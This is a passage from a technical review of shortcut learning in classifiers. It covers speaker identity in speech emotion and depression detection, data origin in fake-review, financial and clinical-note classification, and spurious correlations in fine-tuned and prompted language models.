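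If every clip has three altered copies and 80% of all versions are randomly assigned to training, 99% of the versions in the test set will have at least one other version of the same clip in the training set. A classifier can then find the right answer by recognising the recording, without learning how anyone expresses anger. The four classifiers with altered copies lost 29 to 63 points on the three main databases, with an average of 46. The three without them lost 7 to 31, with an average of 18. The two groups of classifiers also differ in design, so the copies may not explain the whole difference. Training the same four classifiers without copies would show how much the copies contribute.

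Results on a fourth database, EARS, give a further hint. Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested only EmoFormer on it, and accuracy fell from 80.4% to 49.6%. They used 749 clips from 107 speakers, which equals one clip per speaker for each of seven emotions. If the clips are distributed that way, a random split never puts a second recording of the same person expressing the same emotion in the training set. Recognizing the speaker would even mislead a classifier, because that person's other clips all have different labels. The training data could show how the speaker expresses that emotion only through altered copies of the test clip or, since EmoFormer divides recordings into segments, through other parts of it. With so many speakers, a shortage of voices is also unlikely to explain the drop.

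### Two training speakers in SAVEE

The shortage is severe in SAVEE, where the largest losses occurred. Baah-Mensah and Owusu write that holding out one speaker leaves three for training, but their procedure sets aside another for validation, which leaves two. The classifiers had to learn seven emotions from 240 clips of two men, whereas a random split gave them clips from all four. With so few voices, a classifier has little chance of distinguishing how anger sounds in general from how those two men express it.

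The plain convolutional network had one of the lowest scores, classifying 25.0% of the held-out SAVEE clips correctly. Always answering "neutral" would also score 25.0%, so the 14.3% chance level that Baah-Mensah and Owusu use is too low a baseline for accuracy. It is the correct baseline for UAR, and the network's UAR of 21.1% shows that it had learned a little about emotion in new voices.

SAVEE also confounds emotion with the sentence spoken, which holding out speakers doesn't fix. Ten of the 15 sentences for each emotion differ from those for the other emotions. If all four men read the same list, as seems likely, a classifier could learn which sentences go with anger and recognise them in a new voice. RAVDESS avoids this because its actors spoke the same two sentences in every emotion.

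A cleaner audit would use the same test clips and the same number of training clips in both conditions, and change only whether some training clips come from the test speakers. A third condition could include the test speakers in the training data, but only expressing other emotions. Depression researchers have already run the first two conditions.

### Diagnosis from speech

Identity is a much more powerful shortcut in diagnosis, where it is usually a nested attribute. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary program that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If ten measurements of each person are split randomly into training and test sets, the program is always right, because each speed belongs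 to one person and each person has one diagnosis. When it is tested on people who were not in the training set, it misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and its accuracy is about 50%.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a way to measure this in real data. They shuffle the diagnoses among people but keep all of a person's recordings under one label, then split the recordings at random. The shuffled labels have no relation to the disease, so a classifier can predict them only by recognising people. The researchers repeat the shuffle many times and compare the results with the score for the true labels. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues used much the same idea when they gave websites arbitrary reliability labels.

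Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried this on voice recordings from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They started with 11 patients and 11 healthy people, each with at least 100 recordings. They measured AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient's recording above a random healthy person's, which is 0.5 for guessing. With shuffled labels, the AUC was typically about 0.95. It was no higher with the true labels, so there was little sign that the classifier had learned anything about the disease. In a screen-tapping test, the true labels gave a better score than the shuffled ones. Recognising people became harder as the number of participants grew, and with 240 people the AUC for shuffled voice labels was lower.

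They don't extend the test to tasks where one person has several labels, such as emotion recognition, because moving a person's labels as a block makes sense only if those labels are all the same. The near-perfect scores for shuffled diagnoses are therefore not evidence that emotion classifiers memorise speakers in the same way.

Random splits were common in this field. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review by Saeb and colleagues in which 28 of 62 studies with repeated measurements used one. Little and colleagues (2017) defend the practice in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, arguing that splitting by person is not always a valid substitute. The usual theory assumes that training and test examples follow the same distribution, and a split that depends on identity can violate that assumption. If people differ greatly, a classifier trained on only some of them may also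 miss patterns it needs for the rest, and so appear worse than it would be with more data.

Having too few people in the data could reasonably explain some of the lost accuracy, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this in the mPower data. The remedy is to record more people. But a shortage of people can't explain how a classifier predicts shuffled labels.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, ran the better-controlled comparison on interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed. They cut the interviews into 6,545 segments and chose 38 people as test speakers. Half of the test speakers' segments (714) formed a single test set, used with two different training sets. The first training set contained the 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. The second was the same size, but the test speakers' remaining 714 segments replaced 14% of those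 segments.

A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 classifier labeled 97.7% of the test segments correctly when it had trained on the same speakers and 58.7% when it hadn't. The lower figure is barely better than always giving one answer. Another model in the study had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077 with both training sets, which is what a model would score by giving every segment the same label if 54.76% of the segments had that label. The best classifier reached 70.3% accuracy on new speakers.

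Neither the number of training examples nor the difficulty of the test can explain this 39-point drop, but the speaker's voice may not be the only cause. Each person gave one interview, so the shared segments also came from the same room, microphone and conversation. A classifier might gain less from earlier recordings of a patient if the hospital made the new recording on another day. The hospital should also be wary of any such gain, because a classifier that recognises patients and repeats their previous diagnosis would miss a recovery.

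The study also casts doubt on Baah-Mensah and Owusu's suggestion that their wav2vec2 classifier had small losses because pre-training may have removed much of the information about speakers from its features. Yeh and colleagues could identify which of the 38 people was speaking from frozen wav2vec 2.0 features with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing. More likely, pre-training provided good evidence about emotion alongside the information about identity, so the classifier depended less on what it could learn from a handful of actors.

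A classifier tested on new speakers can still use a shortcut if researchers pool several databases. In *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) pooled five databases in which the share of depressed speakers ranged from 11% to 52%. Predicting depression only from which database a recording came from gave an AUC of 0.697.

### Stress during and after exams

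Unlike identity, stress can change from one recording to the next, and it affects how people sound. Jaiswal and colleagues studied it with MuSE, a set of recordings of 28 people at the University of Michigan. They recorded 27 of them twice, during final exams and again afterwards, and the other person only once. Participants watched videos and spoke freely about emotional topics, which produced 2,648 usable utterances, or about 10 hours of speech.

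Eight people rated each utterance for activation, from calm to excited, and for valence. Jaiswal and colleagues divided both scales into low, medium and high. The stress label also had three levels. It came from a questionnaire participants filled in, and was the same for every utterance in a session. Average questionnaire scores for the two sets of sessions were 16.1 and 18.5, so the exams made a fairly modest difference.

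In one study, researchers trained networks to recognise activation or valence from the voice, the words or both, and then tested whether a classifier could detect stress from the networks' features. Chance is an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 0.333. The highest UAR was 0.425, with features from the network that used voice and words to predict activation. With features from the valence networks, it was 0.397 for voice and words together and 0.353 for words alone.

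So these emotion features contained some information about stress, but not much. The stress label never varied within a session, so this finding rests on just 55 sessions. Some of the information could have come from emotion itself. For example, if stressed participants spoke with more activation, activation alone would predict stress slightly better than chance. As with any probe, the result doesn't show that the networks used stress in their predictions.

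Jaiswal and colleagues then used gradient reversal to train the networks to hide stress. They chose versions in which the stress classifier did no better than chance during validation, although a newly trained classifier might still have recovered some information about stress. For the networks that used both voice and words, unweighted average recall (UAR) fell from 0.659 to 0.613 for activation and from 0.666 to 0.641 for valence.

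Although the method was meant to make emotion recognition work better under stress, activation UAR fell by 3.9% for people under high stress, compared with 1.4% under low stress. For highly stressed speech with medium activation, accuracy fell by 22%. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that the raters may be part of the reason, since earlier research had found that stressed speech sounds more neutral to listeners than the speaker intended.

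Gradient reversal did better when the model was tested on a new stress level. Jaiswal and colleagues trained on two of the three levels and tested on the third, each time with new speakers. With voice and words together, gradient reversal raised activation UAR by 0.5 to 3.6 points and valence UAR by 1.6 to 3.0 points. Results for the voice alone were less consistent, and in one of the three tests activation UAR fell from 0.623 to 0.582.

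### Transfer to other databases and scripted speech

Jaiswal and colleagues ran a more demanding test on other people's recordings. They applied the MuSE networks to IEMOCAP, in which ten actors perform scripts and improvised scenes in pairs, and to MSP-Improv, which consists mostly of improvised scenes and conversation between actors. They had no transcripts for MSP-Improv, so they used only the voice.

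The researchers then ran the experiment in the other direction, training on IEMOCAP and testing on MuSE and MSP-Improv. This time they used gradient reversal to hide a different attribute, whether an utterance was scripted. About half of the IEMOCAP utterances are scripted and half are improvised. Actors may express emotion more strongly when they perform a script, so a classifier trained on scripted speech could do poorly on people talking freely.

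| Training data and hidden attribute | Test data | Activation UAR, ordinary → gradient reversal | Valence UAR, ordinary → gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, stress | MuSE, voice and words | 0.659 → 0.613 | 0.666 → 0.641 |
| MuSE, stress | IEMOCAP, voice and words | 0.422 → 0.459 | 0.431 → 0.472 |
| MuSE, stress | MSP-Improv, voice | 0.404 → 0.431 | 0.368 → 0.372 |
| IEMOCAP, scripted or improvised | MuSE, voice and words | 0.430 → 0.463 | 0.429 → 0.468 |
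| IEMOCAP, scripted or improvised | MSP-Improv, voice | 0.414 → 0.402 | 0.410 → 0.439 |

Hiding the attribute helped in most of these transfers, by up to about 4 points. But the activation network lost 24 points when it moved from MuSE to IEMOCAP, and gradient reversal regained fewer than 4 of them. Stress therefore can't account for most of the loss. The two databases also differ in their speakers, microphones and rating scales, and one has acted emotions.

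The gains may not have come from removing stress or scriptedness in particular. Making training harder in almost any way can reduce overfitting, which often helps on new data. The gains on IEMOCAP and MuSE were about the same size for two quite different attributes, which is consistent with part of the benefit being general. Hiding an arbitrary attribute, such as whether an utterance's number in the database is odd or even, would have been a useful control.

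Jaiswal and colleagues offer some evidence that hiding stress has a specific effect. They compared how often an ordinary network and an adversarial network trained to hide stress classified each utterance correctly from its words. The adversarial network had more of an advantage on IEMOCAP utterances with many adverbs or fillers such as "uhh". Earlier research had found that people under stress use more intensifiers such as "really", so a network that had learned to discount these words might well improve. However, the correlations were weak. The strongest, 0.217 for adverbs, explains less than 5% of the variation between utterances.

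Scripts can cause another problem, which this experiment doesn't isolate. If several actors perform the same angry scene, a network can learn to associate its lines with anger, and the sentences in SAVEE may allow the same shortcut. Hiding whether an utterance was scripted wouldn't prevent this. Testing for it would require holding out whole scripts as well as speakers.

### Training against speaker identity

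Several groups used similar methods in 2026 to hide the speaker's identity. Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, point out a weakness of gradient reversal. It rewards the feature extractor whenever the speaker classifier is wrong, even if it confidently predicts the wrong speaker each time.

Choi and colleagues instead train the features to make the speaker classifier as uncertain as possible. If it gives speaker $k$ the probability $p_k$, its uncertainty is the entropy

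$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

With eight training speakers, the entropy $H$ reaches its maximum of about 2.08 when the speaker classifier gives each speaker a probability of one eighth. If the classifier is 99% sure of one wrong speaker, the entropy is below 0.1, so this method wouldn't reward that result. Training minimises $\lambda L - (1-\lambda)H$, where $L$ is the emotion loss and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The speaker classifier is ECAPA-TDNN, a network designed to recognise voices, because a weak classifier might miss traces of speaker identity.

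Choi and colleagues tested this with wav2vec 2.0 on four emotions in IEMOCAP, always testing on new speakers. UAR was 56.5% without hiding the speaker, 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with the entropy method. Other figures in the paper don't support this 4-point gain well. They list ten results for each method, apparently for the validation speakers, and give the entropy method's average as 62.7%. The ten numbers actually average 59.6%, compared with 59.2% when the speaker isn't hidden, and the entropy method was better in only four of the ten. They don't report how well a newly trained classifier could identify speakers afterwards.

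Mi, Ma and Toda (2026), in *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, found a smaller but more consistent benefit from gradient reversal against speaker identity. They trained on emotional speech in four languages and tested on a fifth, in nine combinations. Their full method had a mean unweighted average recall (UAR) of 82.3%, compared with 80.1% without the speaker component. This component improved UAR in all nine combinations, by 1.7 to 2.8 points.

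Six of those nine tests used only 38 German or 42 French clips, so a gain of 2 points is about one more correct answer. The three tests on 1,400 Mandarin clips are more convincing, with gains of 1.7 to 2.2 points. The training speakers in each language came from a different database, so features that conceal the speaker also have to conceal the language and the recording conditions. Because the tests are in a new language, even the Mandarin gains may come more from concealing those differences than from concealing individual voices.

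In depression detection, where each speaker has only one label and the shortcut is strongest, gradient reversal gave no consistent benefit. When Yeh and colleagues tried it with six models, accuracy on new speakers rose by 2 to 4 points in three and fell by 4 to 9 points in the other three. It also did not remove most of the information about speaker identity. In the four models based on wav2vec 2.0, a classifier could still identify the speaker 67% to 94% of the time when the training data included the test speakers.

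These results may be modest partly because emotion and identity depend on the same features of the voice. In *Is Style All You Need?*, Sandler and Ross (2022) fed a simple emotion classifier features from a network trained only to recognise speakers. The classifier distinguished four emotions with 66.5% accuracy in acted speech and 43.3% in natural speech from podcasts. They also found that recordings of a person speaking the same sentence match less well when the emotion differs. A method that removes everything useful for recognising a speaker may therefore also remove some evidence of emotion.

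There is less reason to hide a speaker's identity in acted databases where it doesn't predict the label. The seven labelled clips that Ihori and colleagues gave their model raised its accuracy on new speakers by 9 points, more than any of the emotion studies gained by hiding the speaker's identity. The comparison is rough because the databases differ, and a call centre will rarely have labelled examples of a caller's anger. But a system that serves the same people repeatedly could probably gain more from learning their voices than from hiding their identity.

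## Data origin in fake reviews, financial text and clinical notes

Polak and colleagues pooled five depression databases with different shares of depressed speakers, so a recording's database helped to predict the diagnosis. Data origin is the place or procedure that supplied an example, such as a website, a hospital or a survey. It can also predict the label when researchers combine text from several origins, even if no publication or author appears twice.

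Origin can become a shortcut only if texts from different places look different and also have different label distributions. Removing either difference is enough in principle, and Ding (2024), in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, sorts remedies for pooled hospital data by which one they target. Some even out the labels across hospitals, while others try to stop the model from detecting each hospital's language.

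Data from different sources very often looks different. Tan and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment, "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier learned to tell which of several research collections a photograph came from. The mix of labels also commonly varies between sources, because researchers often collect examples of each label from a different place. Adding a new source of data can therefore make a classifier worse.

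### Who wrote the fake reviews, and where

Training a fake-review detector requires reviews that are known to be fake. Many researchers have recruited people online to write them and copied the truthful ones from sites like Amazon or TripAdvisor. Origin is then a nested attribute, since every fake review comes from the recruitment platform and every truthful one from the shopping or travel site. The recruits have usually never owned the product, so a detector might also learn to recognise a lack of experience with it.

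Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, separated these factors by collecting their own smartphone reviews. They recruited 1,169 people through the research platform Prolific. Phone owners reviewed the phones they had liked most and least, and were randomly assigned to write truthfully or express the opposite of their real opinion. Other participants wrote one positive and one negative review of phones from brands they had never owned. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers, which they treated as truthful, and matched them to the participants' reviews by phone and rating. Filtering left 2,084 reviews from each source.

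Their classifier, an ensemble of randomised decision trees, used words, word pairs, parts of speech and psychological categories of words. They dropped features that didn't vary within each group of reviews, so that phrases found on only one website couldn't reveal the origin. This removed 94% of the words and almost all of the word pairs. They then trained and tested the classifier on six pairs of groups, with both groups in each pair the same size so that guessing would be right half the time.

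| What differs | First group | Second group | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Fake, owners | Truthful, owners | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Ownership | Fake, non-owners | Fake, owners | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| Origin | Truthful, owners | Truthful, Amazon | 88.3% | 85.2% |
| Truthfulness and ownership | Fake, non-owners | Truthful, owners | 66.2% | 74.2% |
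| Truthfulness and origin | Fake, owners | Truthful, Amazon | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| All three | Fake, non-owners | Truthful, Amazon | 88.1% | 87.3% |

Compared with the first row, adding a difference in ownership raised accuracy by 5.9 points for positive reviews and 4.3 for negative ones. A difference in origin raised it by 26.7 and 14.6 points, and both together by 27.9 and 17.4. The paper's discussion gives larger figures of 6–10% for ownership, 21–44% for origin and 25–46% for both, because these are relative increases. For example, "44%" means that 86.9 is 1.44 times 60.3. The margin over guessing better shows how misleading the confounded score would be. For positive reviews, it was 10 points when only truthfulness differed and 37 when origin differed too.

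The third row is the most informative because both sets of reviews in it were supposed to be truthful. The classifier told them apart slightly more accurately than it told participants' fake reviews from truthful Amazon ones. Soldner and colleagues find this odd, and suggest that some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake and so resembled the participants' fakes. That is possible, since sellers have found ways around Amazon's "verified purchase" label. But the result isn't very surprising even if every Amazon review was honest, because a weak clue about truthfulness adds little to a strong clue about origin. For the same reason, a sentiment cue that is right 85% of the time adds nothing to a category rule that is right 90% of the time.

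Participants used more commas than Amazon customers and wrote "smartphone" and "camera" more often. Amazon customers used more social words and, in negative reviews, more personal pronouns, perhaps because they were also writing about deliveries and refunds. A difference in products is a less likely explanation. Although 1,187 of the Amazon reviews were of a different phone from the one they were meant to match, usually one of the same brand, this was true of only 158 of the 723 matched to non-owners. Accuracy in distinguishing non-owners' reviews from Amazon reviews was still as high as in the other comparisons involving origin.

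### What a controlled collection can establish

Soldner and colleagues could change the origin of reviews while holding truthfulness fixed, and change truthfulness while holding origin fixed. A satire corpus labelled by publication doesn't allow a test of how easily a classifier separates articles with the same label by origin alone, because changing the origin also changes the publication in some uncontrolled way. Soldner and colleagues also knew which of the participants' reviews were fake, because they had asked for them. Many other datasets take their labels from a website's own filter, and a classifier trained on those labels learns to imitate the filter.

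The random draw also helps because owners who lied and owners who told the truth should be similar in age, education and writing style, and in ways the researchers never thought to record. Someone who analyses an existing corpus can adjust only for the attributes it lists.

Even so, the first row of the table doesn't measure truthfulness alone. Of the 327 truthful negative reviews, 158 gave the phone three stars, whereas the instructions for fake ones required one or two. Truthful negative reviews also had a more positive tone, so the classifier may have partly distinguished mild criticism from harsh criticism. This could explain why negative reviews seemed almost 10 points easier to classify than positive ones. If so, the 14.6-point effect of origin on negative reviews is an underestimate, because the baseline was too high. Positive reviews have a similar problem. The truthful ones were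 of phones that people liked and the fake ones of phones that they disliked, and "iPhone" was among the words most typical of the truthful ones. Soldner and colleagues take this as a sign that honest reviewers like to mention the brand, but it may just mean that more people liked their iPhones.

Origin also wasn't randomly assigned. Amazon customers chose to write for other shoppers, while participants wrote because a researcher had asked them to. The experiment shows that these differences together have a large effect, but not which of them is responsible. It also lacks known fakes from Amazon. A 2020 study by Fornaciari and colleagues, which Soldner and colleagues discuss, found that crowdsourced fakes differ from fake book reviews that journalists had exposed on Amazon, so a detector trained on crowdsourced fakes might well miss fakes like those on Amazon.

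Soldner and colleagues always trained and tested on the same pair of groups, which measures how much a confound inflates the score. With the same reviews, they could also have trained a detector on participants' fake reviews and Amazon's truthful ones, then tested it on participants' truthful reviews. The third row suggests that it would label most of them fake.

### Companies in financial posts

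A related problem can arise in financial texts even when they all come from the same website. In *Shortcut Learning in Financial Text Mining*, Caron (2022) examined classifiers that judge the sentiment of posts about companies. If most of the training posts about one carmaker are enthusiastic, a classifier may learn to treat the carmaker's name and product names as praise. Company is a crossed attribute here, as product category is in reviews.

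Existing public datasets were often too small or didn't record which company each text was about, so Caron collected and labelled Twitter posts about ten large American companies in five sectors. *Machine Learning for Sequential Data* (Caron, 2025), a dissertation that summarises the study, describes three ways of dividing the posts into training and test sets. The first split was random, the second kept all posts about a company in the same set, and the third kept all posts about a sector in the same set.

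Caron fine-tuned four language models on the posts: BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BART. They did consistently worse on new companies and sectors than on a random split. In the worst cases, the error rate was 29.7% higher for new companies and 27.2% higher for new sectors. These are probably relative increases, so an error rate of 20% would rise to about 26% rather than to about 50%.

If unfamiliar vocabulary were the main cause, new sectors should have been harder for the model than new companies, because under the company split it might still have seen another company from the same industry. The two maxima are close, and the one for new companies is slightly higher. This hints that company-specific cues matter more, though maxima from only ten companies are not conclusive.

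Caron then tried two ways of removing such cues from the text:

- **Entity removal** deletes names, mentions of other accounts and hashtags, such as "Apple" or "Tesla".
- **Vocabulary filtering** also deletes other words that are strongly associated with one company, which would presumably include product names.

These steps reduced the effect of the shortcut by up to 52% for new companies and up to 59% for new sectors, so even at best a good part of the gap remained. The gap may have narrowed because the classifier became more accurate on new companies, or only because it became less accurate on familiar ones. Caron emphasises that the narrower gap gives a more accurate picture of how well the models generalise. That would be true in either case, but only better accuracy on new companies would help someone who wants to use the classifier on them.

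Caron, Müller and Kriebel (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Bias in Machine Learning*, extend the approach to tabular data. They use special splits to detect a shortcut and then leave out the features responsible, a step they call exploratory. Removing a column from a table is easier than removing a company's identity from a text, because dozens of ordinary words may still identify the company.

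### Notes from two hospitals

Medical researchers often pool notes from several hospitals because each hospital has too few labelled notes. Every hospital has its own abbreviations, templates and kinds of patient. If one hospital has more cases of the condition that a classifier is meant to detect, that hospital's abbreviations help predict the condition in the pooled notes.

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* studied this with 4,405 descriptions of patients' social history, labelled for past or current drug abuse. The rate of drug abuse was 41.1% in 2,528 notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 19.8% in 1,877 notes on intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Annotators had deliberately selected many of the notes to include more risk factors, so the difference probably comes from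 how researchers collected the data rather than from the patients, and there is no reason to expect it to last.

In the experiments, the training notes came from patients with a history of drug abuse in 50% of cases for Washington and 20% for intensive care. If a phrase is three times as common in notes on such patients, a note containing it has a 75% probability of drug abuse if it comes from Washington and 43% if it comes from intensive care. A classifier that can recognise the hospital therefore labels the Washington note positive and the intensive-care note negative. If the two rates are swapped, both labels are wrong more often than right. Back-door adjustment gives 59% for both notes if the hospitals are equally common, so it would label both positive. After the swap, only the intensive-care label would usually be right.

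The rates can change for ordinary reasons. Tan and colleagues give the example of a program that detects discussions of what a seriously ill patient wants from treatment. Its training data might combine notes by palliative-care specialists, who routinely have such discussions, with a random sample of notes from emergency admissions. The program will find too many discussions in the specialists' notes if they later begin to screen every patient, and too few in the emergency department's notes if it opens a wing for intensive care planning.

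The 2023 study simulated such changes by training logistic regression on 2,000 notes and testing it on 500, choosing the notes so that the rates varied in 1,287 ways. It measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the notes.

The adjusted classifier scored between 0.90 and 0.94 with words as input and three different mixes of the hospitals, while the ordinary one scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The adjusted classifier was 0.02 to 0.04 better when many more of the positive notes came from intensive care than in training. With features from Sentence-BERT, a language model that represents whole sentences as lists of numbers, it was 0.04 to 0.06 better at the extreme. But the ordinary classifier was 0.01 to 0.02 better with either kind of input when the Washington share of positive notes grew.

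According to the paper, this raises questions about when the method is applicable. The direction of the change seems enough to explain the result. Washington already had the higher rate in training, so a further rise strengthens the link between hospital and label, which helps a classifier that uses the hospital as evidence.

### Later work on pooled notes

*Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* repeated the test with features from Llama 2. It measures sensitivity as the slope of a line fitted to the scores as the rates change, so 0 means no sensitivity. Without adjustment, the absolute slope at one overall rate of drug abuse was 0.028 for Sentence-BERT, 0.016 for plain words and 0.013 for Llama 2. Richer features therefore didn't make the classifier much more robust than plain words did. At another overall rate, adjustment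 reduced the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005 but helped Llama 2 only slightly.

In 2026, Tan and colleagues used the same drug-abuse notes to fine-tune BERT itself. When the link between hospital and label was reversed, accuracy on the group that BERT handled worse was 0.83 after ordinary training and 0.87 after training on balanced data. Predicting death from hospital notes was much harder. Accuracy on the worse group was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.47 after balancing. Social history notes usually mention drug use outright, so a shortcut adds less when predicting drug abuse.

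No stopping point during training gave a robust model, and a good score at the training rates didn't predict a good score after the rates shifted. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend a stress test before deployment, in which developers resample their test data to produce many different rates and record how accuracy changes. In the three pooled collections, the size of the shift explained 86% to 97% of the variation in accuracy on the worse group, so a hospital could label some recent notes to find its current rates and use them to estimate its model's current accuracy.

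For classifiers that fail the stress test, they suggest back-door adjustment or DAPPER, a method from a 2025 article by Ding and colleagues. DAPPER builds on task arithmetic, which edits a trained model by adding or subtracting changes to its weights. The two 2023 studies of these notes tested back-door adjustment only with logistic regression, and Tan and colleagues' benchmark didn't include DAPPER.

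### What each remedy requires

Controlled collection, entity removal and adjustment demand different knowledge, and often this decides which of them is possible.

| Remedy | What developers need to know | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled collection | Which attributes to separate, before collecting anything | Some combinations may be impossible to collect |
| Entity removal | Which words reveal the attribute | Style and ordinary vocabulary remain |
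| Back-door adjustment | The attribute of every training example | It needs several labels for each attribute value |

Entity removal requires the least information. A program can recognise and delete names without knowing which company each post is about, whereas vocabulary filtering needs that information. Neither method requires an estimate of how sentiment differs between companies. But the clues to a text's origin often extend beyond names. Soldner and colleagues removed most of the vocabulary, including words peculiar to one group, and their classifier still identified the origin of truthful reviews 85% to 88% of the time.

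Adjustment doesn't require knowing which words reveal the hospital, but it would be useless for a collection in which every fake review comes from recruits and every truthful one from Amazon. Hospitals usually know where their notes came from, so adjustment suits them better than it suits someone who has downloaded an old dataset of reviews.

Controlled collection is the most expensive of the three, but the only one that can help with attributes nobody has recorded. Tan and colleagues see no effective way to correct for those attributes afterwards, and advise researchers to identify possible confounders before they gather data. However, random assignment prevents confounding only from the attributes it covers. In the smartphone experiment, it balanced the writers but not the star ratings of their negative reviews.

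## Whether large language models and generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

A classifier trained on one labelled collection learns the task along with any accidental correlations between the labels and other attributes. A large language model can classify a review without such training, but whether this protects it from shortcuts depends on how people use it and what it learned earlier.

### Three ways to classify with a language model

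A developer can ask a model for the verdict of a review (zero-shot use), show it a few labelled reviews in the prompt (few-shot use), or fine-tune it on thousands of labelled reviews. In zero-shot use, the model never sees the collection's labels, so a link between category and verdict can't affect it unless the collection was part of its earlier training. In few-shot use, the link can enter through the choice of examples. If four positive examples are about books and four negative ones are about kitchenware, a rule based on category fits them as well as the intended rule does. In fine-tuning, the link changes the model's weights.

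Models also pick up spurious correlations in pre-training, and fine-tuning on a narrow range of texts adds strong new ones, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025). *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models associate certain sentence structures with certain topics, and do worse when a structure appears with a different topic. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because it is unknown whether those models were trained on the instruction data that contains these associations. The paper didn't test reasoning models.

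Few-shot prompting seems to create weaker shortcuts than fine-tuning, the other route that uses labels. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues measured how much a mention of colour biased GPT-3.5's ratings of shoe reviews. Replacing balanced examples in the prompt with one-sided ones raised the bias from 9.5 points to 11.0, whereas fine-tuning DistilBERT on one-sided reviews raised it by almost 14 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that eight examples are too few to create a strong shortcut. The instruction to judge sentiment probably helps too, because it specifies the rule that the examples illustrate. But balancing the examples doesn't guarantee unbiased answers, since the bias was still 9.5 points with balanced ones.

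*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) compared zero-shot use and fine-tuning on the same test data, using six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. One task was to tell from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the confounding attribute. In the fine-tuning data, one gender made up 95% of the people in one occupation and 5% in the other. The second task was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the confounding attribute was an opinion added at the end, such as "I think this solution is correct".

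They then reversed both links in the test data. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the six models. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Use of the model | Occupation | Maths grading |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.762 | 0.113 |
| Zero-shot, averaged over edited texts | 0.792 | 0.609 |
| Fine-tuned on linked data | 0.378 | 0.077 |
| Fine-tuned on linked data, averaged over edited texts | 0.945 | 0.676 |
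| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.945 | 0.791 |

Matton and colleagues edited each test example to make one version for every value of the attribute, then averaged the model's predictions across the versions. This barely changed the zero-shot result for occupation, so the models had relied little on gender before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on data that linked gender to occupation pushed them below chance. In maths grading, the models were far below chance even without fine-tuning, because they tended to agree with the stated opinion. Zero-shot use keeps a model from learning the links in a new collection, but it doesn't remove the links the model already has.

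Fine-tuning has had similar effects on sentiment classification. GPT-2 learned to treat planted actors' names as evidence of sentiment, and Llama 3 8B learned the false rule about ambiance that Wichers and colleagues countered with inoculation prompting.

### Seven planted links in the 2024 benchmark

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, by Zhou and colleagues (not the group that studied shoe reviews), tested fine-tuning more broadly. It divided shortcuts into three classes and planted seven kinds of shortcut across them.

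| Class | What went with the label | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The word "honestly"; any of 15 similar phrases; a country rather than a city | Yelp reviews and emotional texts |
| Style | Formal or casual wording; imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway | The same texts, rewritten by Llama 2 70B |
| Concept | A passage about aroma rather than appearance; an opinion of the aroma that matched the opinion of the palate | Beer reviews |

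In the Yelp training data, the share of reviews containing "honestly" rose by 25 percentage points with each star, from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. Multiplying all of these shares by a setting $\lambda$ could weaken the link between the word and the rating. One test set kept the pattern and another reversed it.

With $\lambda = 1$, BERT's accuracy was lower on the reversed set in all 12 tests, by 12 to 71 points. The largest drop was for "honestly" in the emotional texts, from 91.4% to 20.3%. For formal and casual wording in the same texts, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 30.2%.

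Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. These models lost less F1 than BERT in 33 of 36 comparisons. Similarly, the frozen wav2vec2 features lost less accuracy on new speakers than most other classifiers did. The Llama models' losses depended greatly on the type of link. In the emotional texts, the sentence naming a country or city lowered F1 by at most 0.02 for the three Llama models, but formal or casual wording lowered it by more than 0.3 for each of them.

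Zhou and colleagues conclude that a larger model isn't necessarily more robust. When the shortcut was the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews, F1 fell from 0.723 to 0.161 for Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.514 to 0.472 for the 7B version. This example is weaker than it looks, because the larger model's drop wasn't statistically significant, so its runs must have varied widely. The smaller model also did worse than BERT on the usual test set (0.514 against 0.625), and a model that learns little from fine-tuning may also learn little of the shortcut.

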